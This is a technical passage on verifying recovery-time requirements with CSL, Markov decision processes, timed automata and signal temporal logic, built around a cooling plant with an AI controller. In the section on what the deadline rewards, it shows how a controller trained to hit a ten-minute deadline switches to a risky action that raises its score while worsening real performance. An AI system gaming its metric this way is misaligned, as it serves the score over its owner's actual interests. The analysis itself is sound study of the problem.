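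Phase-type distributions offer a way to correct this while keeping a CTMC. A phase-type distribution is the distribution of the time that a finite Markov chain takes to reach an absorbing state. The plant's own recovery time is an example with two phases, D and H. Nielsen and colleagues give the general formula. Let the row vector a hold the probabilities of starting in each phase. Let the matrix T hold the rates between phases, with minus the exit rates on its diagonal. The probability of having finished by time t is

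1 − a · e^(T·t) · 1

where the final 1 is a column of ones. For the plant, a is (1, 0) and the rows of T are (−0.6, 0.1) and (0, −0.05).

Splitting H into n stages, each with rate n × 0.05, keeps the technician's average at 20 minutes and lowers the standard deviation to 20/√n. With four stages, the probability of recovery within ten minutes is 0.847, and 3.1% of recoveries are unfinished after thirty minutes. Four stages therefore move the ten-minute probability most of the way to the fixed-time value of 0.831, but the thirty-minute percentage has barely begun to fall.

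Modelling a delay more precisely takes more states. A standard deviation of two minutes requires 100 stages, each with a rate of 5 per minute. The chain then has 102 states instead of three, and the ten-minute calculation averages 50 ticks instead of six. State counts multiply in larger systems. Nielsen and colleagues' construction for the later of two parallel repairs, with 100 stages each, needs 10,200 states to track the progress of both. Three such repairs need more than a million. A modeller therefore has to choose which delays to give extra stages. In the plant, the technician's delay is clearly the one to choose, because it accounts for nearly all the late recoveries.

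Sometimes the deadline varies. The servers that the plant cools might tolerate ten minutes without cooling on average, but less under a heavy load. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Pacheco (2002), in *Model Checking CSL Until Formulae with Random Time Bounds*, extend CSL to cover this case. They first calculate a set of coefficients for the deadline's distribution, which may be uniform, gamma or Pareto, among others. These coefficients are in effect Poisson weights averaged over the possible deadlines. The rest of the calculation is the same as for a fixed deadline.

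For the plant, a deadline distributed uniformly between 5 and 15 minutes gives a recovery probability of 0.882, close to the 0.888 for a fixed deadline of 10 minutes. An exponential deadline with the same mean gives only 0.762, because it often expires within the first minute or two.

### When the model is too large

If a model has too many states to store, statistical model checking can estimate the probability by simulation. A program generates random runs from the model's description, checks whether each meets the deadline, and reports the proportion that do. It can also draw the technician's time from any distribution without adding stages to the model.

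The number of runs depends on the accuracy wanted and not on the size of the model. One of the methods that PRISM's manual describes guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ after

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For an error of one percentage point with 95% confidence, N is 18,445. Ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs, whereas uniformization of the plant gets from an error of 0.001 to one of 0.000001 with six more ticks.

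This formula covers the worst case, in which the true probability is one half. A method that estimates the variance from the runs would need only about 3,800 runs for the plant, but its guarantee is approximate. If the owner only wants to know whether the plant meets a bound, a sequential test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The owner must first choose a margin around p, and the result may be unreliable if the true probability lies inside that margin.

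*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) extends the technique to quantiles, such as the time by which 95% of runs have recovered. It uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of the whole estimated distribution at once. By this inequality, the same 18,445 runs are enough to estimate the recovery probability for every deadline to within one percentage point, still with 95% confidence.

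Simulation is weak on requirements of the form "after any disaster" because each set of runs estimates the probability from only one starting state. For the communications service, 18,445 runs from each state without service would take about three billion runs in total. Simulation becomes practical if engineers can identify the worst starting state by reasoning, but if they pick the wrong state, the estimate would not measure the probability from the worst one.

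Simulating a single run can also be slow. Milios, Sanguinetti and Schnoerr (2017), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Continuous-Time Markov Chains via Sequential Bayesian Inference*, note that each run contains a huge number of jumps when a model has large populations or combines fast and slow rates. They propose an approximation that tracks the distribution of unfinished runs. At each small time step, it predicts where those runs will be, removes the part that has reached the target or a forbidden state, and continues with the rest. It approximates the distribution as normal, so a small set of equations describes it however many states there are. On four test systems, the method was highly accurate and often considerably faster than simulation. It can miss a run that reaches the target and leaves again between two steps. A normal distribution also suits counts of many similar components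 much better than it suits a plant with three states.

Large populations allow another simplification when the requirement concerns only one member, such as one cooling unit among thousands that share a repair crew. In *Fluid Model Checking*, Bortolussi and Hillston (2012) assume that the rest of the population follows its average course, which leaves a small chain for the single unit. They prove that the approximation becomes exact as the population grows, though the known error bounds for a finite population are very loose. The small chain's rates change with time because a unit waits longer for repair if it fails when the crew is busy. A unit may therefore have the required probability of recovering by its deadline if it fails at one moment, but not if it fails an hour later.

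## Requiring the recovery to last in a random model

The formula P≥0.85 [ ¬safe U^[0,10] safe ] is true in state D of the cooling plant, because the probability of recovering within ten minutes is 0.888. But a single instant of safety satisfies the until formula, so the recovery need not last. If a sticking valve raised the S-to-D rate from 0.02 to 60 per minute, each stay in range would last one second on average, and the plant would be in range about 0.3% of the time. The recovery probability would still be 0.888.

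The owner also wants the plant to stay in range for 30 minutes after it returns. One way to require this is to put a second probability formula inside the first. Another is to ask how likely a single run is to return in time and then stay in range. The two requirements sound similar but can give very different answers.

### A probability inside a probability

The "always" operator, G, requires a condition to hold throughout an interval, so a path satisfies G^[0,30] safe if the plant stays in range for the next 30 minutes. The probability of this is one minus the probability of F^[0,30] ¬safe, so computing it needs no new algorithm. It is e^(−0.6), or about 0.549, from S, and zero from D and H, where the plant is already out of range.

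P≥q [ G^[0,30] safe ] is a state formula, so it can replace "safe" as the target of the until:

P≥0.85 [ ¬safe U^[0,10] P≥q [ G^[0,30] safe ] ]

The whole formula is true if, with probability at least 0.85, the plant will reach within ten minutes a state from which it will stay in range for 30 minutes with probability at least q. A program evaluates the inner formula first and marks the states where it is true. With q = 0.5, S qualifies because the probability of staying in range for 30 minutes from S is 0.549. The target is then the same as in the basic formula, so the outer probability is again 0.888 and the whole formula is true. With q = 0.6, S does not qualify, so there is no target state, the outer probability is zero, and the whole formula is false.

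The probability jumps because the inner formula turns 0.549 into true or false before the outer calculation begins. At q = 0.5, a plant that holds for 30 minutes half the time scores the same as one that always does. The jump is awkward when the rates are estimates. At the same q, raising the disturbance rate from 0.0230 to 0.0232 per minute drops the outer probability from 0.888 to zero, though it would be very hard to tell the two plants apart by watching them.

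### Returning and staying on the same run

The joint probability avoids the jump. To derive it, we split each run at the moment of its first return. The run enters some safe state s′ at that moment. Because a CTMC is memoryless, the chain in effect restarts from s′, and the two probabilities multiply:

joint probability from s = Σ Pr(first return from s is within α and enters s′) · Pr(safe for β from s′)

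The sum covers all the safe states that a run can enter on its return. The plant has only one such state, so the joint probability from D is 0.888 × 0.549 = 0.487. Fewer than half of all excursions end in time and are followed by half an hour of safe operation. Changing the disturbance rate from 0.0230 to 0.0232 lowers the joint probability only from 0.445 to 0.443.

The sum matters when some recoveries are better than others. Suppose the technician also services the plant, leaving it in a new safe state R with a disturbance rate of only 0.005 per minute. The plant then stays in range for 30 minutes with probability 0.861. The controller's recoveries still lead to S, so the joint probability is 0.831 × 0.549 + 0.056 × 0.861, or 0.505. The nested formula with q = 0.6 would count only the returns to R and give 0.056. In Calder and Sevegnani's communications service, a return to a single barely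 working site would have a smaller weight in the sum than a return to full service.

The calculation takes two backward passes of the kind that programs already use for the basic formula. The first finds the probability of staying safe for β from each safe state. The second covers the time up to α and starts with these probabilities for the safe states instead of ones. For the plant, the second pass starts with 0.549 for S and produces 0.487 for D and 0.216 for H.

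A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to operate, usually needs the joint probability because its claims are typically about incidents, such as "after at least 95% of departures, the plant is back within ten minutes and stays in range for 30". An auditor can check such a claim by counting incidents in a log. The nested formula is about the state the plant reaches, which is useful if someone has to act on that state. For example, an operator might restart the servers only from a state that gives at least a 99% chance of half an hour's cooling.

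The nested formula still gives a lower bound on the joint probability. If it is true with outer bound p and inner bound q, at least a fraction p of runs return in time to states from which the recovery lasts with probability at least q, so the joint probability is at least p·q. For the plant, bounds of 0.85 and 0.5 guarantee a joint probability of at least 0.425, and the true value is 0.487. Someone who needs a joint probability of at least 0.95 could set both bounds to 0.975, but the formula would then wrongly reject a plant that returns in time with probability 0.99 and whose recovery then lasts with probability 0.965, although its joint probability is 0.955.

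### Why plain CSL cannot state the joint requirement

In the version of CSL that most tools use, every until or next operator must be directly inside its own probability operator. An owner who wants to write "until always safe for 30 minutes" must therefore give "always" its own probability bound. In *Model checking timed and stochastic properties with CSLTA*, Donatelli, Haddad and Sproston call this inner bound a "fake" probability because the original requirement doesn't contain one. Setting it to 1 would make the outer probability zero, because no state in the plant guarantees 30 minutes of safety.

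They also prove that no other CSL formula avoids this problem. Their proof uses a four-state chain in which a run makes the right first jump with probability µ and the right second jump with probability µ′, so it makes both with probability µ·µ′. The requirement is that this product be at least some number ζ. Each pair (µ, µ′) is a point in a square. Donatelli and colleagues show that the points where a given CSL formula is true always form a finite number of rectangles, because the formula compares probabilities with fixed bounds. The region where µ·µ′ ≥ ζ has a curved edge, so no finite set of rectangles can match it. The plant can be drawn the same way, with the probability of returning in time along one side of the square and the probability of holding along the other. The nested formula with bounds 0.85 and 0.5 is true in one rectangle, while the region where the joint probability is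 at least 0.48 has a curved edge.

The obstacle does not come from time limits, since the example has none. In *Model Checking Markov Chains with Actions and State Labels*, Baier, Cloth and colleagues overcome it by allowing regular expressions, which are patterns for sequences of states and actions, inside a single probability operator. Their logic, asCSL, can express a product such as µ·µ′. But each expression has only one time interval for the whole sequence, so it cannot specify α and β separately.

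### Timed operators inside one another

Linear real-time logics, such as metric temporal logic, remove the restriction by describing single runs. Timed operators can then sit directly inside one another, with one probability bound around the whole formula. *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains* (2014) uses a variant in which the owner's requirement is

¬safe U^[0,10] G^[0,30] safe

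The inner 30 minutes start at the moment of return, and the formula's probability from D is 0.487.

The ¬safe on the left was redundant in the basic formula, but it matters here because it requires the plant to be out of range until the lasting stay begins. The first return therefore has to be the one that lasts, as in the resilience formula of signal temporal logic. Replacing ¬safe with "true" gives F^[0,10] G^[0,30] safe, which any return within ten minutes can satisfy. For example, if the plant returns at minute 2, leaves at minute 4, returns at minute 7 and then stays in range for an hour, the run satisfies this formula but not the one with ¬safe.

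The probability that some return within ten minutes lasts 30 minutes is 0.540. At most one return in the first ten minutes can last that long, so this probability is the expected number of returns in that time, 0.984, multiplied by the probability that a return lasts, 0.549. The choice between the two formulas depends on how much harm a relapse does. If servers restart as soon as the temperature is back in range, a second failure two minutes later could do more damage than a slower recovery would.

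This freedom makes the calculation harder. Tomita, Hagihara and Yonezaki (2011), in *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking*, define a logic that allows such nesting, but their numerical algorithm covers only formulas in which each timed operator has its own probability bound. For time-bounded formulas like the owner's, they simulate runs and apply a sequential test. Simulation handles both formulas easily, though each run may have to cover 40 minutes of plant time instead of ten, and the result has the usual sampling error.

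### Until formulas with several phases

The original CSL of 1996 did allow several untils in a row inside one probability operator, and Zhang and colleagues made this practical. Their version of the requirement would be

¬safe U^[0,10] safe U^[40,40] safe

A path satisfies it if the plant is out of range until some moment in the first ten minutes and then in range until minute 40. Both intervals are measured from the departure, so a plant that returns at minute 10 has to stay in range for 30 minutes, but one that returns at minute 3 has to stay in range for 37. The owner did not intend to require more of quicker recoveries. The requirement is therefore stricter than the owner's, and its probability is only 0.414.

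This method takes less computation than the more general ones. It combines the chain with a small automaton that tracks the current phase, so the combined chain has at most one copy of each state per phase. The running time is therefore at most the number of phases times that of an ordinary until with the same last time bound. For the plant, the last bound is 40 minutes, or 24 ticks on average.

Plain CSL can express a related formula, G^[10,40] safe, which requires continuous safety for 30 minutes, starting at minute 10. Every run that satisfies it returns to safety within the deadline and stays safe long enough, though not necessarily on the first return. The formula's probability is therefore a lower bound on the probability under the more lenient reading.

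| Requirement | Formula for a run | Probability from D |
|---|---|---|
| The plant returns within 10 minutes | ¬safe U^[0,10] safe | 0.888 |
| Some return within 10 minutes lasts 30 | F^[0,10] G^[0,30] safe | 0.540 |
| The first return is within 10 minutes and lasts 30 | ¬safe U^[0,10] G^[0,30] safe | 0.487 |
| The plant is in range from minute 10 to minute 40 | G^[10,40] safe | 0.464 |
| The first return is within 10 minutes and lasts until minute 40 | ¬safe U^[0,10] safe U^[40,40] safe | 0.414 |

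The language in *A Probabilistic Logic for Verifying Continuous-time Markov Chains* also has untils with several phases, and it counts each interval from the end of the previous phase. But its formulas describe how the probability of being in each state changes over time, without following individual runs. For the plant, the probability of being in range passes 0.84 just before minute 10 and never drops below it again. A formula could therefore require this probability to reach 84% within ten minutes and stay at least that high for 30 more. The plant would satisfy it, even though only 46% of runs are in range for the whole of those 30 minutes, because different runs are out of range at different times.

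### Timed automata

A timed automaton is a diagram of locations and arrows with one or more clocks, which it can test and reset. It follows a run of the chain and accepts or rejects it. Donatelli and colleagues put automata with a single clock inside CSL's probability operator, in place of until formulas. One clock is enough for the owner's requirement:

1. The automaton starts in the location "out" when the plant enters D, with the clock at zero.
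2. If the plant returns while the clock shows at most 10, the automaton moves to "holding" and resets the clock.
3. If the clock reaches 30 while the plant is still in range, the automaton accepts the run.
4. If the plant returns too late or leaves again too early, no arrow fits and the automaton rejects the run.

In the third step, the automaton moves because time has passed, without any jump in the chain. Donatelli and Haddad note that some definitions of the logic omit such moves. Without them, an automaton can accept only at the plant's next jump after the 30 minutes. This works for the plant because it always leaves S eventually. If the modeller had deleted the disturbance rate, there would be no next jump, and the automaton would never accept a plant that stays in range forever.

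With one clock, the calculation needs only familiar tools. Between resets and clock limits, the chain behaves as an ordinary CTMC, so uniformization gives the probabilities for each stretch, and linear equations join the stretches. Solving these equations can take a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one such method has a worst-case complexity that includes the cube of the number of states, about 6 × 10^16 for Calder and Sevegnani's chain. But the owner's automaton never goes back to an earlier location, so a program can work through the stretches in order, and the calculation reduces to the restart sum.

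Accepting any return within the deadline is harder. The automaton must track how much of the ten minutes is left after a relapse and time the stay after each return, so the natural automaton has two clocks. *Model Checking of Continuous-Time Markov Chains Against Timed Automata Specifications* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar case, in which a robot must reach its goal within 10 time units without spending more than 2 in any grey zone. One clock measures the time since the robot set out, and the other measures its time in the current zone. Neither the one-clock logic nor asCSL can express this requirement.

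Their method works with any number of clocks, but with more than one it leads to a system of integral equations, which they approximate with partial differential equations. *Topologies of Stochastic Markov Models* (2014) suggests a way to avoid these equations. It shows that a simple class of one-clock automata can approximate any requirement with several clocks, or any formula of metric temporal logic, as closely as desired. The analyst would then use the faster one-clock algorithms and accept a small error in the probability.

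## When the controller can choose how to recover

So far the plant's AI controller has had only one way to correct the temperature. Suppose it can now choose between two actions in state D. The fast action keeps the original rates. The steady action adjusts the cooling more gently, so it takes longer on average but never ends in a call to the technician.

| Action in D | Rate to S | Rate to H | Recovery within 10 minutes if the controller always uses it |
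|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.888 |
| Steady | 0.3 | 0 | 0.950 |

A CTMC cannot represent the controller's choice of how to recover, so we use a continuous-time Markov decision process (CTMDP), in which each state has a list of actions and each action has its own rates. A scheduler, or policy, determines which action to take. Once we fix a scheduler, the probability of recovering by the deadline is a single number, as in a CTMC. Otherwise, we can only give a range, from the lowest probability under any scheduler to the highest.

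The relevant end of the range depends on who makes the choices. In *Optimal Continuous Time Markov Decisions*, Butkova, Hatefi and colleagues (2015) ask whether some rule meets the requirement if the designer controls the choices, and whether all rules do if nobody controls them. The range of 0.372 to 0.515 for the Google file system belongs to the second case, since nobody chooses how servers fail.

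*Model Checking Algorithms for Markov Automata* (Hatefi and Hermanns, 2012) defines CSL for models with choices so that a probability formula is true only if it holds under every rule for making those choices. In the plant, the probability of recovering in time is 0.886 under the worst rule and 0.964 under the best. The formula P≥0.95 [ ¬safe U^[0,10] safe ] is therefore false in D, even though the controller can achieve 95%. An owner designing the controller should check the maximum probability instead.

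### A best action that depends on the time left

The best rule uses the steady action until about 3.07 minutes remain, then switches to the fast one. This gives 0.964, which neither action gives on its own.

To derive this, let v(t) be the best probability of recovering from D with t minutes left, and let h(t) = 1 − e^(−0.05t) be the probability from H. A jump to S raises the probability of success from v to 1, and a jump to H lowers it from v to h. The best rule always takes the action with the higher expected gain per minute, so

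dv/dt = max { 0.5(1 − v) − 0.1(v − h), 0.3(1 − v) }

with v(0) = 0. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2020), in *On Decidability of Time-Bounded Reachability in CTMDPs*, give the general form of this equation, with one line for each state. Solving it from t = 0 upwards builds the rule backwards from the deadline.

The fast action is better when 0.2(1 − v) > 0.1(v − h), which means that its extra chance of returning outweighs its risk of landing in H. Since 1 − h = e^(−0.05t), this simplifies to

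1 − v > e^(−0.05t)/3

In words, the fast action is better as long as the probability of missing the deadline from D is more than a third of the probability from H. With no time left, both probabilities are 1, so the fast action is best at the very end. While it remains best, the probability of missing from D is the one already calculated for the original plant, (9/11)e^(−0.6t) + (2/11)e^(−0.05t). It equals a third of the probability from H when

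(9/11)e^(−0.55t) = 1/3 − 2/11

which gives t = ln(27/5)/0.55, or 3.07 minutes. With more time than that, the steady action is better. The probability of missing from D then shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.3t), much faster than the probability from H, so there is no second switch.

At the switch, the probability of missing the deadline is 0.286. The 6.93 minutes of steady action before the switch multiply this by e^(−2.08), or 0.125, so with ten minutes left the probability of missing is 0.036 and that of recovering is 0.964. The worst rule reverses the order, using the fast action until 4.4 minutes remain and then the steady one.

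The technician is the reason for the switch. With ten minutes left, the steady action would almost certainly meet the deadline, and a visit to H gives up that chance. With two minutes left, the steady action would miss the deadline 55% of the time, so a visit to H gives up less.

### What the deadline rewards

Under the best rule, the controller takes a risk near the deadline that it avoids earlier, because any recovery after the deadline counts as a failure, whether it comes at minute 11 or minute 40. The table compares the best rule with the steady action alone, assuming that the controller returns to the steady action after the deadline.

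| | Always steady | Switch with 3.07 minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| Excursions that miss the deadline | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Excursions waiting for the technician at the deadline | 0 | 1.6% |
| Average overrun when the deadline is missed | 3.3 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| Average overrun over all excursions | 10 seconds | 23 seconds |

Switching prevents more than a quarter of the misses but more than doubles the total time spent out of range after the deadline. Whether the owner should want this depends on why the limit is ten minutes. If the servers shut down at minute ten and no further damage can occur, switching is the right choice. But if ten minutes is a round number in a contract and the servers keep getting hotter after it, switching makes the plant perform worse while improving its score. Training a controller to meet the deadline, with a clock among its inputs, rewards it for switching.

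Writing "correcting" instead of ¬safe on the left of the until forbids H but hardly changes the rule. The switch moves from 3.07 to 2.68 minutes before the deadline, because most runs that enter H that late would have missed the deadline anyway, and all misses count the same in the formula.

A separate penalty for entering H works better. Suppose a recovery in time earns 1 point and entering H before the deadline subtracts c points, whether or not the technician then arrives in time. In the equation, h − c replaces h. With c = 1, the controller waits until 1.24 minutes remain before switching to the fast action. With c = 2 or more, it never switches. Just before the deadline, the fast action produces 0.2 more recoveries per minute than the steady one but adds 0.1 visits to H per minute, so it is worth using only if the penalty for a visit is less than the value of two recoveries. The owner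 has to choose c, since it can't be derived from the deadline or the required probability.

### What the controller can see and when it can decide

The 0.964 figure applies to a controller whose rule for choosing actions is timed, meaning it can use the time left, and late, meaning it can change the action at any moment. An early rule fixes the action when the system enters a state and keeps it until the next jump. An untimed rule can use the sequence of states the system has passed through, but not the time.

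| Type of rule | Best choice in the plant | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timed, late | steady, then fast for the last 3.07 minutes | 0.964 |
| Timed, early | steady | 0.950 |
| Untimed | steady | 0.950 |

A timed early rule would choose the fast action only on entering D with less than about 6.3 minutes left. That never happens here, because every excursion enters D once, with the full ten minutes left. If the required probability were 96%, the owner would need a controller that can both track time and switch actions after entering D. Many controllers act only on current sensor readings, and these would need the time since the departure as another input.

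In *Finite Optimal Control for Time-Bounded Reachability in CTMDPs and Continuous-Time Markov Games*, Rabe and Schewe prove that there is always a best rule that depends only on the current state and the time left, and that changes its choice of actions only finitely many times. Remembering the route to the current state, or choosing at random, cannot improve on it. They extend the result to games in which a controller tries to reach the target and an opponent, representing worst-case weather for example, tries to prevent it. Their *Optimal Time-Abstract Schedulers for CTMDPs and Markov Games* (2010) shows that a best rule also exists for controllers without a clock, and that after a finite number of steps it settles on one fixed action for each state.

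The distinction between early and late rules also affects how to enter a model into a program. Storm, Modest and IMCA analyse Markov automata, in which the controller chooses in states that the system leaves immediately (van de Glind, Volk and Willemse, 2026, *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability*). The random waiting happens in other states, where there is nothing to choose. A direct translation of the plant would give the controller one choice at the start of each excursion, and the program would compute 0.950. To get close to 0.964, the modeller has to add frequent jumps back to the state where the controller chooses, for example to represent a control cycle that runs every second.

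### Bounding the best value

The plant has a formula for its switching time, but a model with thousands of states may have many switching times that no program can write down exactly. Even deciding whether some rule beats a given probability is harder than for a CTMC. Majumdar and colleagues prove that a procedure can always do this, but their proof assumes Schanuel's conjecture. They also show that deciding without that assumption whether a rule without a clock can be optimal would settle a long-standing open problem about linear systems. Practical algorithms therefore compute a lower and an upper bound and narrow the gap.

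Butkova and colleagues do this with uniformization, which replaces continuous time with random ticks. Their algorithm, Unif+, gets its lower bound from rules that can count ticks but have no clock. The count approximates the elapsed time, and the approximation improves as the ticks become more frequent. The upper bound comes from imaginary rules that are given in advance the number of ticks before the deadline. A real controller doesn't have this information, so it can't do better. Faster ticks make the information less useful, because the number of ticks becomes more predictable. The algorithm doubles the tick rate until the bounds are as close as the user requires.

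For the plant, the first round uses 0.6 ticks per minute, as before, and puts the best value between 0.953 and 0.982, so some rule meets a 95% requirement. The second round uses 1.2 ticks per minute and narrows the range to between 0.957 and 0.969. Deciding whether any rule meets a 96% requirement would take at least one more round.

The calculation also gives the controller a rule that achieves the lower bound. The real plant has no ticks to count, so the controller has to generate random ticks of its own and choose its action based on how many it has generated.

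Butkova and colleagues compared Unif+ with four other algorithms on seven families of models, in about 2,350 configurations. The largest model had more than two million states. The other algorithms divide the time before the deadline into short steps and approximate the best value on each. Unif+ was fastest in nearly all the tests with early rules and in about two thirds of those with late ones. It did less well at high precision, which requires very frequent ticks. On the Google file system with late rules, an algorithm that adapts the length of its steps was fastest more often. No algorithm was best in every test, and nothing a modeller would know beforehand predicted which would be best.

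One way to improve on this is to analyse only part of the model. In *Continuous-Time Markov Decisions based on Partial Exploration*, Ashok, Butkova and colleagues (2018) simulate runs and keep only the states visited. They then solve this smaller model twice, treating every unexplored state as a dead end for the lower bound and as a success for the upper one. If the bounds are too far apart, they simulate more runs. On their version of the Google file system, which has 1.48 million states, Unif+ had not finished after 30 minutes. With partial exploration, it finished in two seconds and visited 105 states. Partial exploration saves no time when success requires passing through most of the model. On a job-scheduling problem, it slowed Unif+ from 6 seconds to 99. These tests allowed an error of 0.01, which is small enough for a 90% requirement but too large for one of 99.9%.

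Van de Glind and colleagues deal with rates that engineers know only as ranges. If the steady action's rate is between 0.25 and 0.35, always using it gives a recovery probability between 0.918 and 0.970. The owner would then want one rule that meets the requirement for every rate in the range. The method can determine whether such a rule exists, and it can also divide the range into rates that meet the requirement and rates that don't. Most checks that needed only one suitable set of rates finished within a second, but dividing the range often reached the 15-minute limit. The method approximates continuous time with short fixed steps, and reducing the resulting error tenfold took about ten times as long. On chains without choices, the older tool PRISM-PSY was much faster.

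### Checking a trained controller

All these algorithms search for the best or worst rule, but an owner who has already trained a controller wants to know how good its rule is. If the controller always takes the same action in a given state, we can turn the CTMDP back into a CTMC by keeping only the rates of the chosen action in each state. The earlier methods then apply unchanged. If the controller's choice also depends on the time, the result is a chain whose rates change at known times. For the plant's best rule, a program would use the steady rates for 6.93 minutes and the fast rates for 3.07 minutes.

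The tool COOL-MC automates this step for neural networks in models with discrete time steps. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of blood-platelet stocks, uses it to check a controller trained on 25,000 simulated episodes. The tool computes the network's action in the starting state, adds the states to which that action can lead, and repeats this for each new state. It then passes the chain to Storm. The chain omits states that the controller never reaches, so it can be much smaller than the full model. A companion study of bridge maintenance, also titled *COOL-MC* (2026), covers controllers that receive observations of the state instead of the state itself. The procedure would be the same for a CTMDP, with rates in place of transition probabilities.

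Calculating the best value is also useful. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses the best probability any policy can achieve as the reference for policies that language models write. If the plant's trained controller scored 0.888, it could still be improved, because the best value is 0.964. If it scored 0.96, a much higher probability would require different equipment or a faster technician.

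The division into states limits how accurate the resulting CTMC can be. D covers every out-of-range temperature, but a real network reads the temperature itself and may act differently within D. If it uses the fast action above 30 °C and the steady action below, it has no single action in D. The modeller can split D into a warm state and a hot one, with rates for moving between them. Giving D the average of the two actions' rates would be simpler but could be badly wrong, because the excursions still in progress near the deadline are likely to be the hot ones. A network with internal memory poses the same problem because it can react differently to identical readings. A network that can set a valve to any position has no finite list of actions, and controllers for continuous physical dynamics generally need other methods.

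When splitting the states is impractical, the owner can leave the choice in D open and use the whole range of recovery probabilities. However the network chooses between its two actions, the probability lies between 0.886 and 0.964. These bounds hold only if each action's rates are the same at every temperature that D covers. If the fast action is more likely to fail at 35 °C than at 28 °C, even the lower bound of 0.886 may be too high.

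## Writing recovery and durability in signal temporal logic

A formula in signal temporal logic (STL) describes a single signal, so it doesn't need the inner probability bound that plain CSL does. A short formula can require the signal to recover within α and then stay recovered for at least β. But small changes to the formula can decide whether a plant that recovers well from every disturbance passes or fails.

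### Predicates and timed operators

STL formulas are built from threshold predicates, which compare a number calculated from the signal with a constant. For the cooling plant, "safe" can stand for the predicate "temperature ≤ 27 °C". The number may combine several measurements. In Chen and colleagues' drone simulation, for example, one predicate is true when the drone is within a metre of its delivery point.

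Every formula is true or false at each time t of the signal:

| Formula | True at time t when |
|---|---|
| threshold predicate | the signal passes the comparison at t |
| ¬φ | φ is false at t |
| φ ∧ ψ | both are true at t |
| φ U^[a,b] ψ ("until") | ψ is true at some time t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ is true at every time from t up to but not including t′ |
| F^[a,b] φ ("eventually") | φ is true at some time from t + a to t + b |
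| G^[a,b] φ ("always") | φ is true at every time from t + a to t + b |

A formula has a truth value at every time, so it is itself a true-or-false signal. Maler and Ničković use this to check long formulas. Their program computes the signal for each predicate, then for the formulas that apply operators to those predicates, and so on up to the whole formula.

Chen and colleagues work in discrete time, where t counts steps and each value lasts until the next step. They write the holding time as G^[0,β), with a round bracket that excludes the end of the interval. If the plant takes a reading every minute and β is 30, the formula checks 30 readings, each covering one minute, while a square bracket would add a 31st reading.

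### Four ways to require a recovery

| Template | Formula | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded response | G (¬safe → F^[0,α] safe) | returns that last only one step |
| Stabilization | F^[0,α] G^[0,β) safe | failed returns before one that lasts |
| Resilience formula, R(α, β) | ¬safe U^[0,α] G^[0,β) safe | anything after the first return has lasted β |
| Triggered R | G (¬safe → R(α, β)) | any number of excursions, if the plant recovers properly from each |

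Bounded response is what Boufaied and colleagues call a response property, in which an effect must follow every occurrence of a cause, possibly within a time limit. Here the cause is being out of range and the effect is being back in range. Like the weaving car, a signal that flickers between unsafe and safe at every step satisfies bounded response, even when α is 1.

As in the random model, stabilization also allows a later return if the first one fails. Take α = 3, β = 2 and the trace false, true, false, true, true, where each entry gives the value of "safe". At time 0 the trace satisfies stabilization, because a two-step stay begins at time 3. It does not satisfy R, because the first return lasts only one step. Maler and Ničković's circuit requirement has the stabilization form, with a trigger in front. It therefore allows a signal to drop below 1, rise again and settle within the 600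 time units, which is reasonable if only the final settling matters.

Chen and colleagues chose the first return because they also want to measure how long a recovery takes and how long it lasts. If they allowed several returns, it would be unclear which one to measure.

Even triggered R limits the total time out of range only indirectly. With the owner's values, a plant that repeatedly spends ten minutes out of range and then 30 in range satisfies it, though it is out of range a quarter of the time. Some standards limit the total directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, cite one for power grids that allows the voltage to exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in any minute. They add an operator that counts the steps at which a condition holds, and state that plain STL cannot express such totals. In discrete time, a formula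 could in principle list every acceptable combination of steps, but requiring ten safe steps out of 20 would mean listing 184,756 combinations.

### A ten-step trace

The following trace has two complete excursions, one at time 0 and one from time 3 to time 5. A third begins at time 9. The table again uses α = 3 and β = 2, with T for true, F for false and a question mark where the answer depends on later readings.

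| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | F | T | T | F | F | F | T | T | T | F |
| ¬safe → F^[0,3] safe | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | ? |
| F^[0,3] G^[0,2) safe | T | T | F | T | T | T | T | T | ? | ? |
| R(3, 2) | T | T | F | T | T | T | T | T | F | ? |
| ¬safe → R(3, 2) | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | ? |

The plant recovers from both complete excursions within three steps and then stays in range for at least two, so R is true at all four violating instants from 0 to 8 (times 0, 3, 4 and 5). But "always R" is false over the same period because R is false at times 2 and 8.

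At both of these times the plant is in range but about to leave. R is true at time 2 only if a two-step stay begins then, or if the plant is out of range then and begins such a stay later. The first condition fails because the plant is out of range at time 3, and the second fails because it is in range at time 2. The same reasoning applies at time 8.

### "Always R" allows only one excursion

The argument works for any trace in discrete time when β is at least 2. Suppose the condition holds at time t but not at t + 1. For R to be true at t, there must be a time t′, no earlier than t, from which the condition holds for β steps. If t′ = t, those steps include t + 1, where the condition fails. If t′ is later than t, the until operator requires ¬safe at t, but the condition holds there. R is therefore false at t.

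Therefore, if R is true throughout an interval, the condition cannot fail again within that interval once it holds. It must also hold for another β − 1 steps after the interval ends, because R is true at the final instant too. "Always R" allows at most one excursion, which must already be under way when the interval begins.

For a plant that starts in range, this makes "always R" stricter than "always safe". Over an eight-hour shift with a β of 30 minutes, the plant would have to stay in range for eight and a half hours. Under the earlier model's rates, the probability of that is about 4 in 100,000, and a faster return from excursions would not raise it.

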